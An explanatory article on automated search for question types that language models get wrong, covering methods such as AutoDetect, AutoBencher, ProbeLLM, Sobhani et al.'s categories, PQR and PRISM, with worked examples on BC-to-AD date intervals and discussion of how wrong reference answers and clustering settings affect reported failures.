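# Automated search for the kinds of questions a language model gets wrong

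## What the search looks for and the parts it needs

Automated weakness search tests a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude that produces text in reply to text. One program writes questions and puts them to the model, a second model marks the answers, and the search uses the marks to choose the next questions. The search produces a list of question types that the model gets wrong unusually often, such as questions about intervals between ancient dates or about one particular tax rule. Developers can use the list to decide what training data to collect, and buyers can check whether it includes anything they need the model to do.

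Benchmarks are the more familiar way to test language models. Each is a fixed set of questions that every model answers, and the score is usually the share of correct answers. Benchmarks are useful for tracking progress but poor at finding the kinds of questions a model gets wrong.

### Why an average score hides weak spots

If a 1,000-question benchmark has ten questions on one topic and a model gets nine of them wrong, those errors lower its score by 0.9 points. For a model that scores around 80%, that is less than the score's sampling error of about 1.3 points, so nobody reading only the total would notice the weakness.

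An average score can hide a model's weak areas. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke down the results of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on a mathematics benchmark called MATH. The model correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric figures. Averages can also mislead comparisons between models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) studied 15 openly available models and found that in 29.5% of all pairs, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports. Among pairs with nearly equal overall accuracy, the median overall difference was 1.24 points, but the typical difference within a subject was 4.70.

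Existing benchmarks can have too few questions to score a model topic by topic. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) divides machine learning into 40 topics, following textbook chapters. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions, has 21 machine learning questions, or about one for every two topics. MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, has 85. Islam and colleagues therefore generated 970 questions, about 24 per topic. On these, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranged from 58% on its worst topics to 100% on its best.

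Even 24 questions per topic give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A score of 14 out of 24 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true accuracy anywhere from about 39% to 76%. Narrowing that to five points either way takes close to 400 questions per topic, or some 15,000 for the 40 topics. Islam and colleagues report a generation cost of $515 for 1,854 questions across all their subjects, and at that rate 15,000 questions would cost a little over $4,000. That is affordable for one field at one level of detail, but not when nobody knows in advance which field to look in or how finely to divide it.

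A search asks few questions where the model does well and many where it does badly. A benchmark cannot do this, because its authors choose the questions before any model answers them. *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmarks are designed to rank a series of models and do not adapt to the answers of a particular one.

### Origins

Software testers have long checked programs' outputs without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this practice to language software with a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid, with capabilities such as vocabulary or negation down the side and kinds of test across the top. Many of the tests come from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for, for example, a negation, a positive verb and a thing. The software fills the slots with every combination, producing sentences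 such as "I didn't love the food". A commercial program for detecting the sentiment of a text failed 76.4% of the time on simple negations like this. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it, though they still had to think of the tests themselves.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write test questions for a large chatbot. A classifier for offensive text flagged tens of thousands of the chatbot's replies. The researchers were looking for harmful behaviour, and DeepMind's announcement of the work presented the method as one component among many. Between 2024 and 2026, other groups used similar methods to find ordinary mistakes in mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and instruction following. Their frameworks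 include AutoDetect, AutoBencher, EvalTree, ACE, FACT-AUDIT, APT and ProbeLLM.

### The parts and the loop

The *target model* is the model being searched for weaknesses. A *generator* writes the questions. It is usually another language model, but it can also be a template with slots. When the test is a conversation, a *simulated user* takes the person's place. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) defines a simulated user as a model that produces the user's turns.

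The *judge model* decides whether the target's answer counts as a failure. This is easier when it can compare the answer with a *reference answer* already established as correct. Some searches add a *stand-in model* because the target is slow or expensive to query. The stand-in is either a cheaper model that answers in the target's place or a model trained to predict where the target will fail.

One model can fill several of these roles. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4 for both their reference answers and their scores. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated users often act as judges too, since they supply both the user's turns and the feedback on how the conversation went. Combining roles saves effort, but a model that misunderstands the subject when it writes a reference answer is unlikely to catch the error when it judges. For this reason,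 Islam and colleagues used models from different companies for writing their questions and for checking them.

Names for the parts vary. Islam and colleagues call the model under test the "subject model", and others call it the "target". "Test model" is best avoided because it can mean either the model that asks the questions or the model under test.

The parts work in a loop: the generator proposes a question, the target answers it, the judge marks the answer, and the program records the result, which guides the choice of the next question. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) formalize this loop in *PROBELLM*. Call the question *x*, the target's answer *f(x)* and the reference answer *y\*(x)*. A checking function *V* compares the two answers and returns 1 if the target's is correct and 0 if it is not, in which case *x* is a failure. After *t* questions, the program holds a history *H(t)*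 of the questions asked and the verdict on each. A rule called the policy uses *H(t)* to produce question *t* + 1, and the loop repeats until the question budget runs out. An ordinary benchmark also fits this description, but its policy ignores the history.

### A small invented run

Suppose the questions ask how many years separate two dates, and the budget is six questions. The calendar has no year 0, since AD 1 directly follows 1 BC, so the interval between a BC date and an AD date is the sum of the two year numbers minus one.

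| Step | Interval asked for | Reference answer | Target's answer | Verdict | Failures so far on BC-to-AD questions | Choice of next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1066 to 1215 | 149 | 149 | pass | 0 of 0 | Try much older dates |
| 2 | 44 BC to AD 14 | 57 | 58 | fail | 1 of 1 | Same form, new dates |
| 3 | 31 BC to AD 70 | 100 | 101 | fail | 2 of 2 | Keep the BC date, drop the AD one |
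| 4 | 490 BC to 323 BC | 167 | 167 | pass | 2 of 2 | Cross into AD again, longer interval |
| 5 | 753 BC to AD 476 | 1,228 | 1,228 | pass | 2 of 3 | Return to shorter intervals |
| 6 | 27 BC to AD 68 | 94 | 95 | fail | 3 of 4 | Budget spent |

The search stores every row, including passes. The pass at step 4 is as useful as a failure because it is evidence against the idea that the target cannot handle BC dates at all. Huang and colleagues store the same four items for each question (the question, the reference answer, the target's answer and the verdict). They also count how many follow-up questions the program has tried from that point and how many of those the target failed.

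The program uses only the verdict column to decide where to search next. If the judge had mistakenly marked the answer at step 1 as wrong, the search might well have spent the rest of its budget on questions about the Middle Ages.

### Three uses of the word "simulation"

ProbeLLM chooses its questions by tree search, a technique also used in game-playing programs. The search builds a branching record of attempts and returns to the branches that have been successful. Each "simulation" is a single attempt in which the real target model answers one new question and the judge checks the answer.

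In research on conversation, the word means that a model plays the user. The target is again real, and the person is not.

A stand-in model simulates the target and answers the questions in its place. Zeng and colleagues did without either model. They chose a set of weaknesses, generated artificial scores for a "hypothetical" model that did worse on the matching questions, and checked how well different methods recovered the chosen weaknesses. They could not have run this check on a real model, because nobody has a full list of its true weaknesses.

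In a report, "1,000 simulations" may mean 1,000 questions put to the target model, 1,000 artificial conversations with it, or no contact with it.

### Failure cases, failure modes and regions

Steps 2, 3 and 6 of the invented run each produced a *failure case*, a single question on which the judge marked the target's answer wrong. All three answers are one too high, as if the target counted a year 0. Huang and colleagues call a recurring pattern like this a *failure mode*, and they define it by how the model goes wrong rather than by what the question is about.

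A *region* is a set of related questions. In the example, the region is every question about the time between a BC date and an AD date. A topic, a template or a written description can define a region. So can closeness in an embedding space, where each text is a point and texts with similar meanings are near one another.

Huang and colleagues treat a failure mode as a subset of the failures, so the target has failed every question in a mode and a failure rate would be meaningless. The BC-to-AD region also contains step 5, which the target got right, so its failure rate is meaningful. So far the target has failed three of the region's four questions. Modes and regions don't have to coincide. The missing-year slip could also occur in questions about an emperor's age at death, and the BC-to-AD region could contain a different mode if some of its questions named events without giving their dates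 and the target got those dates wrong.

Huang and colleagues propose scoring a search by adding up the failures it finds in each failure mode, counting no more than a fixed number *m* from any one mode. The score is the sum over modes *k* of min(*n(k)*, *m*), where *n(k)* is the number of failures found in mode *k*. With *m* set at 3, nine failures of a single kind score 3, while three failures of each of three kinds score 9. Without the cap, the program could inflate its score by asking one hard question repeatedly with new numbers. They acknowledge that the score is hard to optimise directly and use it as a guide for designing the search.

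### Finding a weakness and measuring how common it is

The target failed half of the questions in the invented run, but we can learn very little about the target from that 50%, because the program picked five of the six questions based on earlier answers. To measure a failure rate, we have to state which questions the rate covers and then draw from them without regard to how the target has been doing. For example, Zeng and colleagues define a weakness as poor performance on questions from a stated source, and they check it on a separate sample from that source. The 76.4% failure rate that Ribeiro and colleagues found for negation is also well defined, but it covers only sentences generated for the test, and real customers may phrase their complaints quite differently.

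The "error rate" that Huang and colleagues report is the share of generated questions that the target got wrong, and it depends heavily on how the questions are generated. In one comparison they changed only the search method, keeping the same target (Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta), question-writing model and source of starting questions. The target got 86% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, 67% of AutoDetect's, and 46% of those from PAIR, a method for getting round a model's safety training that they adapted to the task. Since the target was the same throughout, these differences don't reflect its ability. Cheng and colleagues call their equivalent figure an "identification success rate", which is a better name because it makes clear that the figure measures how well the search works.

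Finding a weakness takes much less evidence than measuring it. A single failure case, if the question is sound and the verdict correct, shows that the target can go wrong on intervals that cross from BC to AD. Estimating how often it does requires testing it on several hundred new pairs of dates drawn at random. How much the weakness matters in use also depends on the share of users' questions that ask for such an interval. If that share is one in 10,000, even a failure rate of 75% on those questions produces less than one such wrong answer per 10,000 questions.

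## Dividing questions into regions, before or after the search

Measuring a region's failure rate requires deciding which questions belong to the region. A designer can do this before the search by listing the kinds of question to try, or the program can collect failures first and then look for groups among them. The invented run on dates used the second method. Nobody had listed BC-to-AD intervals in advance, and the program identified that region from the model's first wrong answers.

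Choosing regions before the search ensures that the search covers every region on the list, but it will miss any weakness that nobody thought to list. Grouping failures after the search can reveal unexpected weaknesses, but only among the questions the search happened to try, and different grouping methods can produce different regions.

### Regions fixed in advance

The most exact way to define a region is with a question template, a sentence with gaps and a rule for what may fill each gap. For example, the template "How many years passed between *a* BC and AD *b*?" produces 400,000 questions if *a* runs from 1 to 800 and *b* from 1 to 500, and the formula *a* + *b* − 1 gives the reference answer to each. Anyone can tell whether a question belongs to the region, and a program can draw new questions from it at random. QuickScope, a method for certifying hard regions, uses templates of this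 kind.

A designer can split a template further by restricting its parameters, for example to intervals of less than a century. This helps when the target fails in only one part of the range. But somebody still has to think of the template. All 400,000 questions share one wording, so if the target fails them, the cause may be the phrasing rather than the calendar calculation.

A topic taxonomy divides a field into subjects and the subjects into smaller ones, as Islam and colleagues did with their 40 machine learning topics, and a language model writes questions for each. SEA, a search for gaps in factual knowledge, starts from a large knowledge base instead. Taxonomies can cover abilities that no formula expresses, such as writing in a given tone. But their borders are vaguer, and the topic of a failed question reveals little about how the target went wrong.

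One of the trigonometry questions that Cheng and colleagues collected gives the sides of a triangle as 7, 24 and 25 and asks for the angle opposite the longest side. The angle is 90 degrees, since 7² + 24² = 25², but the language model Mistral Large answered about 82.82 degrees. The model may have chosen the wrong formula or made an arithmetic mistake with the right one, and the label "trigonometry" does not distinguish between these errors.

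### How AutoDetect revises its taxonomy

AutoDetect, published in 2024, starts with a taxonomy and adds to it during the search. GPT-4 plays three roles, each with its own prompt.

The *Examiner* receives a description of a task (in these experiments, instruction following, high-school mathematics or Python coding) and breaks the task into categories, each with at most six "knowledge points". For example, one category of instruction following covers rules about which words an answer must avoid. People revised the taxonomies only lightly.

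The *Questioner* takes one knowledge point and writes five questions on it. The target answers them, and a scoring model rates each answer out of ten. A score of three or less counts as a failure. The Questioner then reads earlier questions along with their scores and writes a new one meant to score below three. It does this ten times, so each knowledge point takes 15 questions and a full category of six knowledge points takes 90.

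The *Assessor* looks for gaps in the taxonomy. It receives the current taxonomy, the target's average score on each entry and a selection of bad answers. It can either declare the taxonomy comprehensive or propose one new entry and explain how the bad answers led to it.

A proposal goes back to the Examiner, which accepts it if the new point covers an important part of the task, differs enough from the existing points, and involves only text. Accepted points join a queue, and the search of that category ends when the queue is empty. Each new point is a guess about where the target is weak, since the Examiner can accept a point without evidence that the target fails on it. The Questioner tests the guess with its next 15 questions.

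The additions differed between target models. Within the category of simulated scenarios, the Assessor added business, humorous and financial scenarios for Llama2-7B-Chat, an early chat model from Meta. For the later Llama3-8B-Instruct it added emotive, perspective and multilingual scenarios, and for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 it added historical, poetic and satirical ones. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that AutoDetect finds weaknesses specific to each model. But they also report that repeated searches of the same model find different problems, though the overall failure rate stays fairly steady. Some of the difference between the three lists could therefore be due to chance, and comparing lists from several runs on a single model would show how much.

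Starting from a list spreads the questions out. The same researchers compared AutoDetect with PAIR and with OPRO, another method in which a language model improves its prompts by trial and error. PAIR and OPRO repeatedly targeted a few weaknesses, while AutoDetect's questions were more evenly distributed. The comparison somewhat favours AutoDetect, because the researchers sorted all the questions into AutoDetect's categories, and only AutoDetect's questions had been generated to fill those categories.

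### Recovering regions from the failures

ProbeLLM forms its groups after the search, using the failure cases it has stored. Huang and colleagues want groups that reflect how the target fails, and they argue that embedding only the questions would not produce them.

An embedding places texts by their meaning, and a question's meaning does not include the target's mistake. Suppose the target fails three questions:

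- It gives the interval from 27 BC to AD 68 as 95 years, because it counts a year 0.
- It gets the interval between two Roman battles wrong, because it misremembers the date of one of them.
- Asked the age in AD 20 of a tree planted in 10 BC, it answers 30 instead of 29, again because it counts a year 0.

The first and third failures have the same cause, but an embedding of the questions would probably group the first two, since both are about Roman history, and place the third, about a tree, elsewhere. The error is visible only when the target's answer is compared with the reference answer, not in the questions themselves.

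ProbeLLM therefore adds a description of the error. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, compares the target's answer with the reference answer and describes the mismatch. ProbeLLM appends this description to the question and embeds the combined text, so the position of a failure *x* is *z(x)* = emb(*x* ‖ error(*x*)), where ‖ joins two texts end to end. The first and third failures above should now move closer together, because both descriptions mention an extra year.

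The topic still influences the groups because the combined text includes the question. If the question is long and the description of the error is short, the topic may well dominate. Huang and colleagues don't report how the groups would change without the error descriptions, and some of their groups seem to be based on topic. One group they found for GPT-5.2 centres on hyperfine splitting in electron spectroscopy, which is a subject rather than a kind of mistake.

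ProbeLLM then clusters the points with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds places where many of them lie close together. Each crowded place becomes a cluster, and isolated points stay outside as "noise". The user sets the minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters.

The share of failures that ended up in no cluster ranged from 31.7% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these failures may be one-off slips, and others may be the first sign of a weakness that the search never followed up. A report that lists only the clusters omits both kinds.

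Finally, a language model writes a description of each cluster. For all but the smallest clusters, it works from three kinds of evidence:

- **Central failures**, those nearest the middle of the cluster, show the typical error.
- **Edge failures**, from the outskirts of the cluster, show how far the error extends.
- **Nearby successes** are the closest questions to the edge failures that the target answered correctly.

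The successes are included to keep the description from claiming too much. In the invented run, one success could be the interval from 490 BC to 323 BC. A model given only the failures might write "struggles with ancient dates", but a model that also sees this success has reason to write "adds a year when an interval crosses from BC to AD". For clusters below a set size, ProbeLLM supplies all the failures and no successes, so those descriptions lack this safeguard.

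One cluster concerned database design. When asked to design a database for a public library, the target made a separate table for authors and another linking authors to books, but it also left an author column in the table of books. Anyone correcting an author's name would have to do it in two places, which the separate table should prevent. The model's description covers this error and also gives a root cause, that the target copies common layouts without checking whether they obey the rules. That is speculation, since the clustering provides no evidence about causes.

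Five annotators, all computer science students, checked the results. In an "intruder test", they saw five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 93.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. The intruder test shows that failures in the same cluster resemble each other. It is weaker evidence that the clusters group failures by the type of mistake, because an annotator can often spot a database question among four questions on bit arithmetic without looking at the mistakes.

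The clusters also depend on the algorithm's settings. Huang and colleagues repeated the clustering with five values for each of two settings. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster at least once, they calculated how often the pair did so across the settings. The average was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the target. They call this robust, but at the lower end, these pairs shared a cluster only slightly more than half the time on average.

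### What the number of clusters can show

For four targets, Huang and colleagues compared the clusters in ProbeLLM's failures with those in the same model's failures on existing benchmarks.

| Target model | Clusters from benchmarks | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Clustered failures from benchmarks | Clustered failures from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 19 | 241 | 239 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 18 | 150 | 191 |
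| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 | 228 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 | 121 | 108 |

ProbeLLM's failures fall into more and smaller groups, and this isn't because it had more failures to sort. The last two columns give the total failures, calculated by multiplying each number of clusters by the average cluster size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the totals are almost equal. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ProbeLLM had far fewer failures and still produced more clusters.

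The 19 clusters could be 19 separate weaknesses, or a smaller number that the search reached from 19 starting points. ProbeLLM uses part of its budget on variants of earlier questions, for example by replacing one name with another. If the target fails several variants, they form the kind of tight group that HDBSCAN detects. Ordinary benchmarks contain fewer such families, so their failures are likely to merge into larger, looser clusters.

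A second comparison has a similar problem. The researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and from the benchmarks and clustered them together. Few clusters contained both kinds, which they take as a sign that ProbeLLM finds new failure modes. But questions written by GPT-5.2 may differ from benchmark questions in length and style, and embeddings can reflect those differences even when the underlying weakness is the same.

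The number of clusters also depends on which model writes the questions. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, ProbeLLM found 6 clusters when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 11 when Llama-3.3-70B did.

Comparisons between targets are harder still, because weaker models produce more failures from the same number of questions. Across 12 targets, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues conclude that models with more errors have more varied ones, but the same correlation would appear if every model's errors were equally varied and larger sets of failures split into more clusters. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 16 clusters and GPT-5.2 had 5, but the difference is much smaller relative to their number of failures. At 400 questions each, their error rates of 75% and 29% mean roughly 300 and 115 failures, or 5.3 and 4.3 clusters per hundred failures.

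The count is a fair sign of whether one set of failures is more scattered than another, provided the generator, the settings and the number of failures are the same for both. It doesn't measure how many weaknesses the target model has or how often the model fails within each one.

### Categories in plain language

Clustering groups questions first and describes each group afterward. In *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*, Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025) write the descriptions first and then find the questions that match. They start with questions that a model has already answered and a record of how well the model did on each.

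A language model first reads the questions in batches of about 50 and proposes categories, each with a title and a description. To check each category for vagueness, a model then tries to decide whether each of 20 sample questions belongs to it. If the model is unsure about two or more, the program discards the category. Finally, a model sorts all the questions into the remaining categories, and the program calculates the average score in each. The program also removes near-duplicates and categories that score close to the overall average.

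The first stage produced 128 categories from 1,000 questions. The vagueness check left 67, and removing duplicates and categories with unremarkable scores left 7. One of the discarded categories was "Multi-Step Problem Solving with Domain Knowledge", where the model was unsure about 73 of 265 questions.

Because the starting data includes successes, we can compare each category's score with the average. In one experiment, people had chosen between answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus. (A "failure" here is a lost comparison, and the losing answer need not be wrong.) Sobhani and colleagues used 30% of the data to find categories and the rest to score them. People preferred Llama's answer 52% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when the request was to make a text clearer or more professional. Of the five categories tested, only this one differed significantly from the average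 after a correction for multiple tests. People preferred Llama's answer 60% of the time in the psychological insight category, but that difference could be due to chance.

Small categories can mislead even when their descriptions are good. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 60% overall and 37% on network operations, a significant drop. CodeLlama-70B scored 49% overall and 39% on network operations, and the researchers present this as a category where the weaker model wins. But the percentages fit 22 and 23 correct answers out of 59, a difference of one question.

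The same researchers grouped the questions in the preference data by their embeddings, without any information about the answers. They used k-means, which puts every point into one of a chosen number of groups, here 20. They saw no pattern in the groups. One group contained questions about quantum entanglement, a video-game character, an eye condition, and capybaras and meth. These questions have little in common except that they are short requests for facts, which suggests that embeddings can group questions by form as well as by topic.

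Describing regions in words makes them readable but leaves their borders uncertain. When people saw one question from inside a region and one from outside, and chose which belonged, they agreed with Claude 3 Opus 92% of the time. When they had to judge whether a single question belonged, agreement fell to 83%. A region's failure rate is therefore uncertain too, because it depends on which questions are counted as inside.

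Self-Challenge, the method in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), also produces descriptions in words, but it starts from known errors and relies on people to help improve the descriptions. GPT-4 reads questions it has failed, summarizes the patterns behind them, and uses those patterns to write more questions. People comment on the new questions, GPT-4 refines the patterns, and the cycle repeats. This process produced eight patterns, including text manipulation and questions that contain assumptions.

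GPT-4 then wrote 1,835 questions from the eight patterns, and people supplied the reference answers. GPT-4 answered only 44.96% correctly. The patterns were also hard for Claude 3 and Llama 3 in a pilot study, so they seem to be difficult for language models of that time in general, not just GPT-4. The human work makes the method slower than ProbeLLM's clustering, but unlike ProbeLLM's descriptions, the patterns have been used as instructions for writing new questions.

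### Two tests of a usable region

A region passes the first test if someone who has seen none of the failures can write new questions that belong to it, using only its description. "Complex math questions" fails because people disagree about what is complex. The vagueness check that Sobhani and colleagues use approximates this test with less work, but it relies on recognizing members of a region, which is easier than writing them.

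A precise description of an error can fail the test too. "The answer is one year too high" is accurate, but nobody could write questions from it without knowing when the error occurs. The description has to include the conditions, such as an interval that starts in BC and ends in AD.

The second test is whether the target fails new questions from the region more often than similar questions from outside it. Sobhani and colleagues ran something close to this test on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. They used an early Claude model's errors to identify four weak categories, including age calculations and unit conversions. Claude 3 Opus then wrote 370 new questions in these categories, with five existing questions as examples each time. Four Claude models that scored 88% to 90% on the benchmark scored 10 to 38 percentage points lower on the new questions.

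This is encouraging, but Claude 3 Opus wrote the reference answers as well as the questions. If some of those reference answers were wrong, the targets would have lost points for correct answers. The new questions may also have been harder than the benchmark's for reasons unrelated to the categories. People can check the reference answers, and the same model can write a second set of questions in categories where the targets do well. If scores fall on those questions too, the categories are not the cause.

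A region can pass one test and fail the other. It is easy to write new questions for "questions about ancient dates", but the target in the invented run would be able to answer many of them, such as the interval between two BC dates. "The interval from 44 BC to AD 14" will probably keep producing failures, but it is so narrow that a second person can do little with it except ask the original question again.

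## Writing the questions and simulating the exchange

Whoever writes a new question for a region usually has to supply its reference answer too. A formula can give the answer for intervals between BC and AD dates, but in most other regions a language model has to supply it. When the target is as capable as the generator, a question that is too hard for the target is probably also too hard for the generator, so the reference answer may be wrong.

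### Giving the generator an advantage

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, deal with this by giving the generator something that the target lacks. They call it privileged information, and it varies with the subject:

- For history, science and economics, the program looks up the topic on Wikipedia and passes the most relevant articles to the generator, GPT-4. The generator writes questions that make sense without the articles but whose answers the articles confirm.
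- For mathematics, the generator writes each question together with Python code that works out the answer. The program runs the code and stores the result as the reference answer.
- For other languages, the generator writes the question and answer in English from Wikipedia articles, and a translation system converts both.

The target receives only the question. Finding a date in an article is easier than recalling it, and writing code for a long calculation is easier than doing the calculation unaided. The generator can therefore set questions that it would get wrong without its tools, so it doesn't have to be a stronger model than the target.

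An earlier system, LM-Examiner, wrote its questions from the generator's memory alone. ChatGPT answered more than 97% of those correctly, but only about 60% of AutoBencher's. The documents and code that AutoBencher uses probably explain only part of this difference, because it also steers towards topics on which models have scored badly.

The easiest way to make a question hard is to ask about something obscure, so Li and colleagues accept a topic only if it is on a list of important ones, such as topics whose Wikipedia pages have more than a set number of views. Some of the weaknesses they found are in fairly well-known subjects. Google's Gemini Pro was among the strongest models on existing history benchmarks, but it did worse than some much smaller models on Fordism and the Permian extinction.

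The generator's advantage also can limit what a failure shows about real use. A target that gets a derivative wrong without Python might get it right with Python. Many products now let the model run code, so a failure in the test may never occur in those products.

ProbeLLM (2026) lets its generator run Python for exact calculations and search the web for facts, both to write a question and to establish or check the answer. If its code fails, the generator receives the error message and can retry up to three times. After that, the program discards the question without counting it toward the budget. The generator can also reword an existing question without changing its meaning, which tests whether the target is sensitive to phrasing.

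Huang and colleagues found that the generator mainly used Python to write questions and a more even mix of Python and web search to answer them. Questions made with these tools produced failures more often than reworded questions. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, a question cost between 5 and 10 cents on average, including judging.

These methods need questions with a definite answer that a document or calculation can supply. Huang and colleagues therefore leave out requests such as writing a letter of condolence, which has no single correct reply. This excludes much of what people ask language models to do.

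### How many failures can come from wrong reference answers

Tools reduce errors in the reference answers but don't eliminate them. In an audit of ProbeLLM's questions, human annotators judged 93.6% answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and found 93.6% of the reference answers correct. ProbeLLM's questions scored higher on all three measures than those from AutoDetect and PAIR.

An error rate of 6.4% in the reference answers can account for a much larger share of the recorded failures. When the reference answer is wrong and the target's answer is right, the two don't match, so the judge marks a failure.

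Two of the targets, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had an observed failure rate of 36% on questions derived from the MMLU benchmark. We would expect 6.4 of every 100 such questions to have wrong reference answers. If the target answers all of those correctly, they account for 6.4 of the 36 failures, or 18%. In general, if *r* is the share of wrong reference answers and *F* is the observed failure rate, wrong reference answers can explain at most *r*/*F* of the failures.

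| Target model | Starting benchmark | Observed failure rate | Largest share due to wrong references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MMLU | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | SuperGLUE | 21% | 30% |

The problem grows as models improve. A stronger target makes fewer real errors while the generator makes as many mistakes as before, so the generator's mistakes make up a larger share of what the search reports.

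The 18% is an upper bound because it assumes that the target correctly answers every question that has a wrong reference answer. Suppose instead that the target has the same true accuracy, *a*, on these questions as on the rest, and that the judge marks every answer to them as a failure. Then 0.36 = 0.936 × (1 − *a*) + 0.064, which makes *a* about 68%. False alarms are 0.064 × 0.68, or about 4.4%, of all answers and about 12% of the failures.

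Both figures also assume that the 6.4% applies to all the questions put to these targets. If the annotators had checked only questions that the target failed, the 6.4% would already be a share of the failures and would not need to be divided by 36%. Anyone repeating the calculation for another search should therefore audit a large random sample of everything the generator wrote. Finding six or seven wrong references among 100 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 13%, and at 13% the upper bound would be 36% of failures instead of 18%.

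Unanswerable and ambiguous questions can cause false alarms too. If no question had more than one defect, 16.4% of the questions would be defective, and those questions could account for up to 46% of the failures. The true maximum is probably much lower, because an unanswerable question is also likely to have a wrong reference answer.

Removing most of this error takes little work. False alarms occur only among the questions marked as failures, so a person can remove them by checking 36 of every 100 reference answers.

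### Questions that a customer might ask

A question can have a correct reference answer and still be one that no user would ask. *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for natural-sounding questions that still cause failures. It tested a shopping assistant that answered questions about 100 vacuum cleaners, nappies, sofas and televisions. The assistant was built on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

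PQR stands for Prompt-Query-Refinement. The generator uses a prompt and product information to play a shopper who asks a single question. PQR then improves the questions in two ways.

It rewrites individual questions by altering letters, words or sentences, or by giving the shopper a personality, a tone or a situation. It keeps the versions that drew the least helpful answers. It also rewrites the generator's prompt. A model reads the earlier questions and answers, notes which questions sounded unnatural and which features made the assistant fail, and turns these notes into new instructions. Each round produces three new prompts. One builds on strategies that have worked, another tries contrasting strategies, and the last targets the kinds of unhelpfulness that have come up least.

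To score realism, the researchers had models from three companies rate how human each question sounded on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating correlated with human ratings at 0.73. Experts in the field also rated 50 questions from each method on a scale of 1 to 3. To score diversity, the researchers measured how much the questions differed in meaning and in wording.

Lu and colleagues collected questions from real shoppers for comparison, which matters because more diversity isn't always better. Questions from a method called TAP were more varied than the shoppers' questions, scoring 197 against 89 on one measure of vocabulary.

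The table compares PQR with four other methods. GEPA and ACE improve the generator's prompt, while TAP and PAIR rewrite individual questions.

| Method | Unhelpful answers | Realism, rated by models (1–5) | Realism, rated by experts (1–3) | Difference in meaning between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 31.6% | 1.83 | 1.51 | 0.58 |
| TAP | 33.4% | 2.31 | 1.55 | 0.56 |
| ACE | 39.6% | 2.66 | 1.66 | 0.43 |
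| GEPA | 45.6% | 3.81 | 2.24 | 0.36 |
| PQR | 56.3% | 3.66 | 2.50 | 0.55 |
| Real shoppers | not given | 4.51 | 2.69 | 0.53 |

In this experiment, the methods with more realistic questions generally found more failures, even though a generator that can write strange questions has more ways to confuse the assistant. Realism traded off against diversity. GEPA's questions sounded natural but resembled one another, while TAP and PAIR produced varied questions that sounded odd. PQR's questions came close to the shoppers' in both realism and diversity.

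The expected tradeoff between realism and failure rate did appear in a separate study of unsafe answers, where PQR produced the most realistic scenarios but not the highest failure rate. An assistant can easily be unhelpful about an ordinary question, but it may take a more contrived question to get a harmful answer.

One of PQR's examples shows how rewriting can damage a question. An early version asked how many audio inputs a television had and whether the shopper could use a 3.5mm cable. After rewriting, it read "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The assistant gave the number of inputs and ignored the connector. The rewriting had removed the "and" that made the connector a separate question, so a human salesperson might well have missed it too. Lu and colleagues nevertheless treat the answer as a sign that the assistant is brittle.

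The 56.3% measures how well PQR searches. Asking the same assistant the real shoppers' questions would give a better idea of how often it fails customers.

### Scripted conversations

Some failures appear only over several turns, such as when an agent cancels a subscription without first checking the customer's identity. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) uses scripts to test for these failures. Chaitanya and Gundakaram work for Yellow.ai, which provides customer-service agents, and they tested 35 of these agents.

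A language model reads the business's requirements and writes a set of test cases. Each contains the customer's lines in order, a list of conditions for passing, and invented replies from the business's other software. One condition might require the agent to look up the product before asking why the customer wants to cancel. The invented replies steer the conversation into a particular branch, for example by reporting that the account is already cancelled.

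The program sends the customer's first line to the agent. If the agent tries to use a piece of software, the program returns the invented reply, so the test never touches a real account. The program then sends the rest of the script one line at a time. A judge model reads the whole transcript and checks each condition.

The tests are meant to cover normal requests, unusual replies from the software, software failures, and cases where the agent must use exact wording. Simple agents had 23 tests on average and complex ones had 112. This gives good coverage of the stated requirements, but PRISM's four performance measures don't include realism or diversity.

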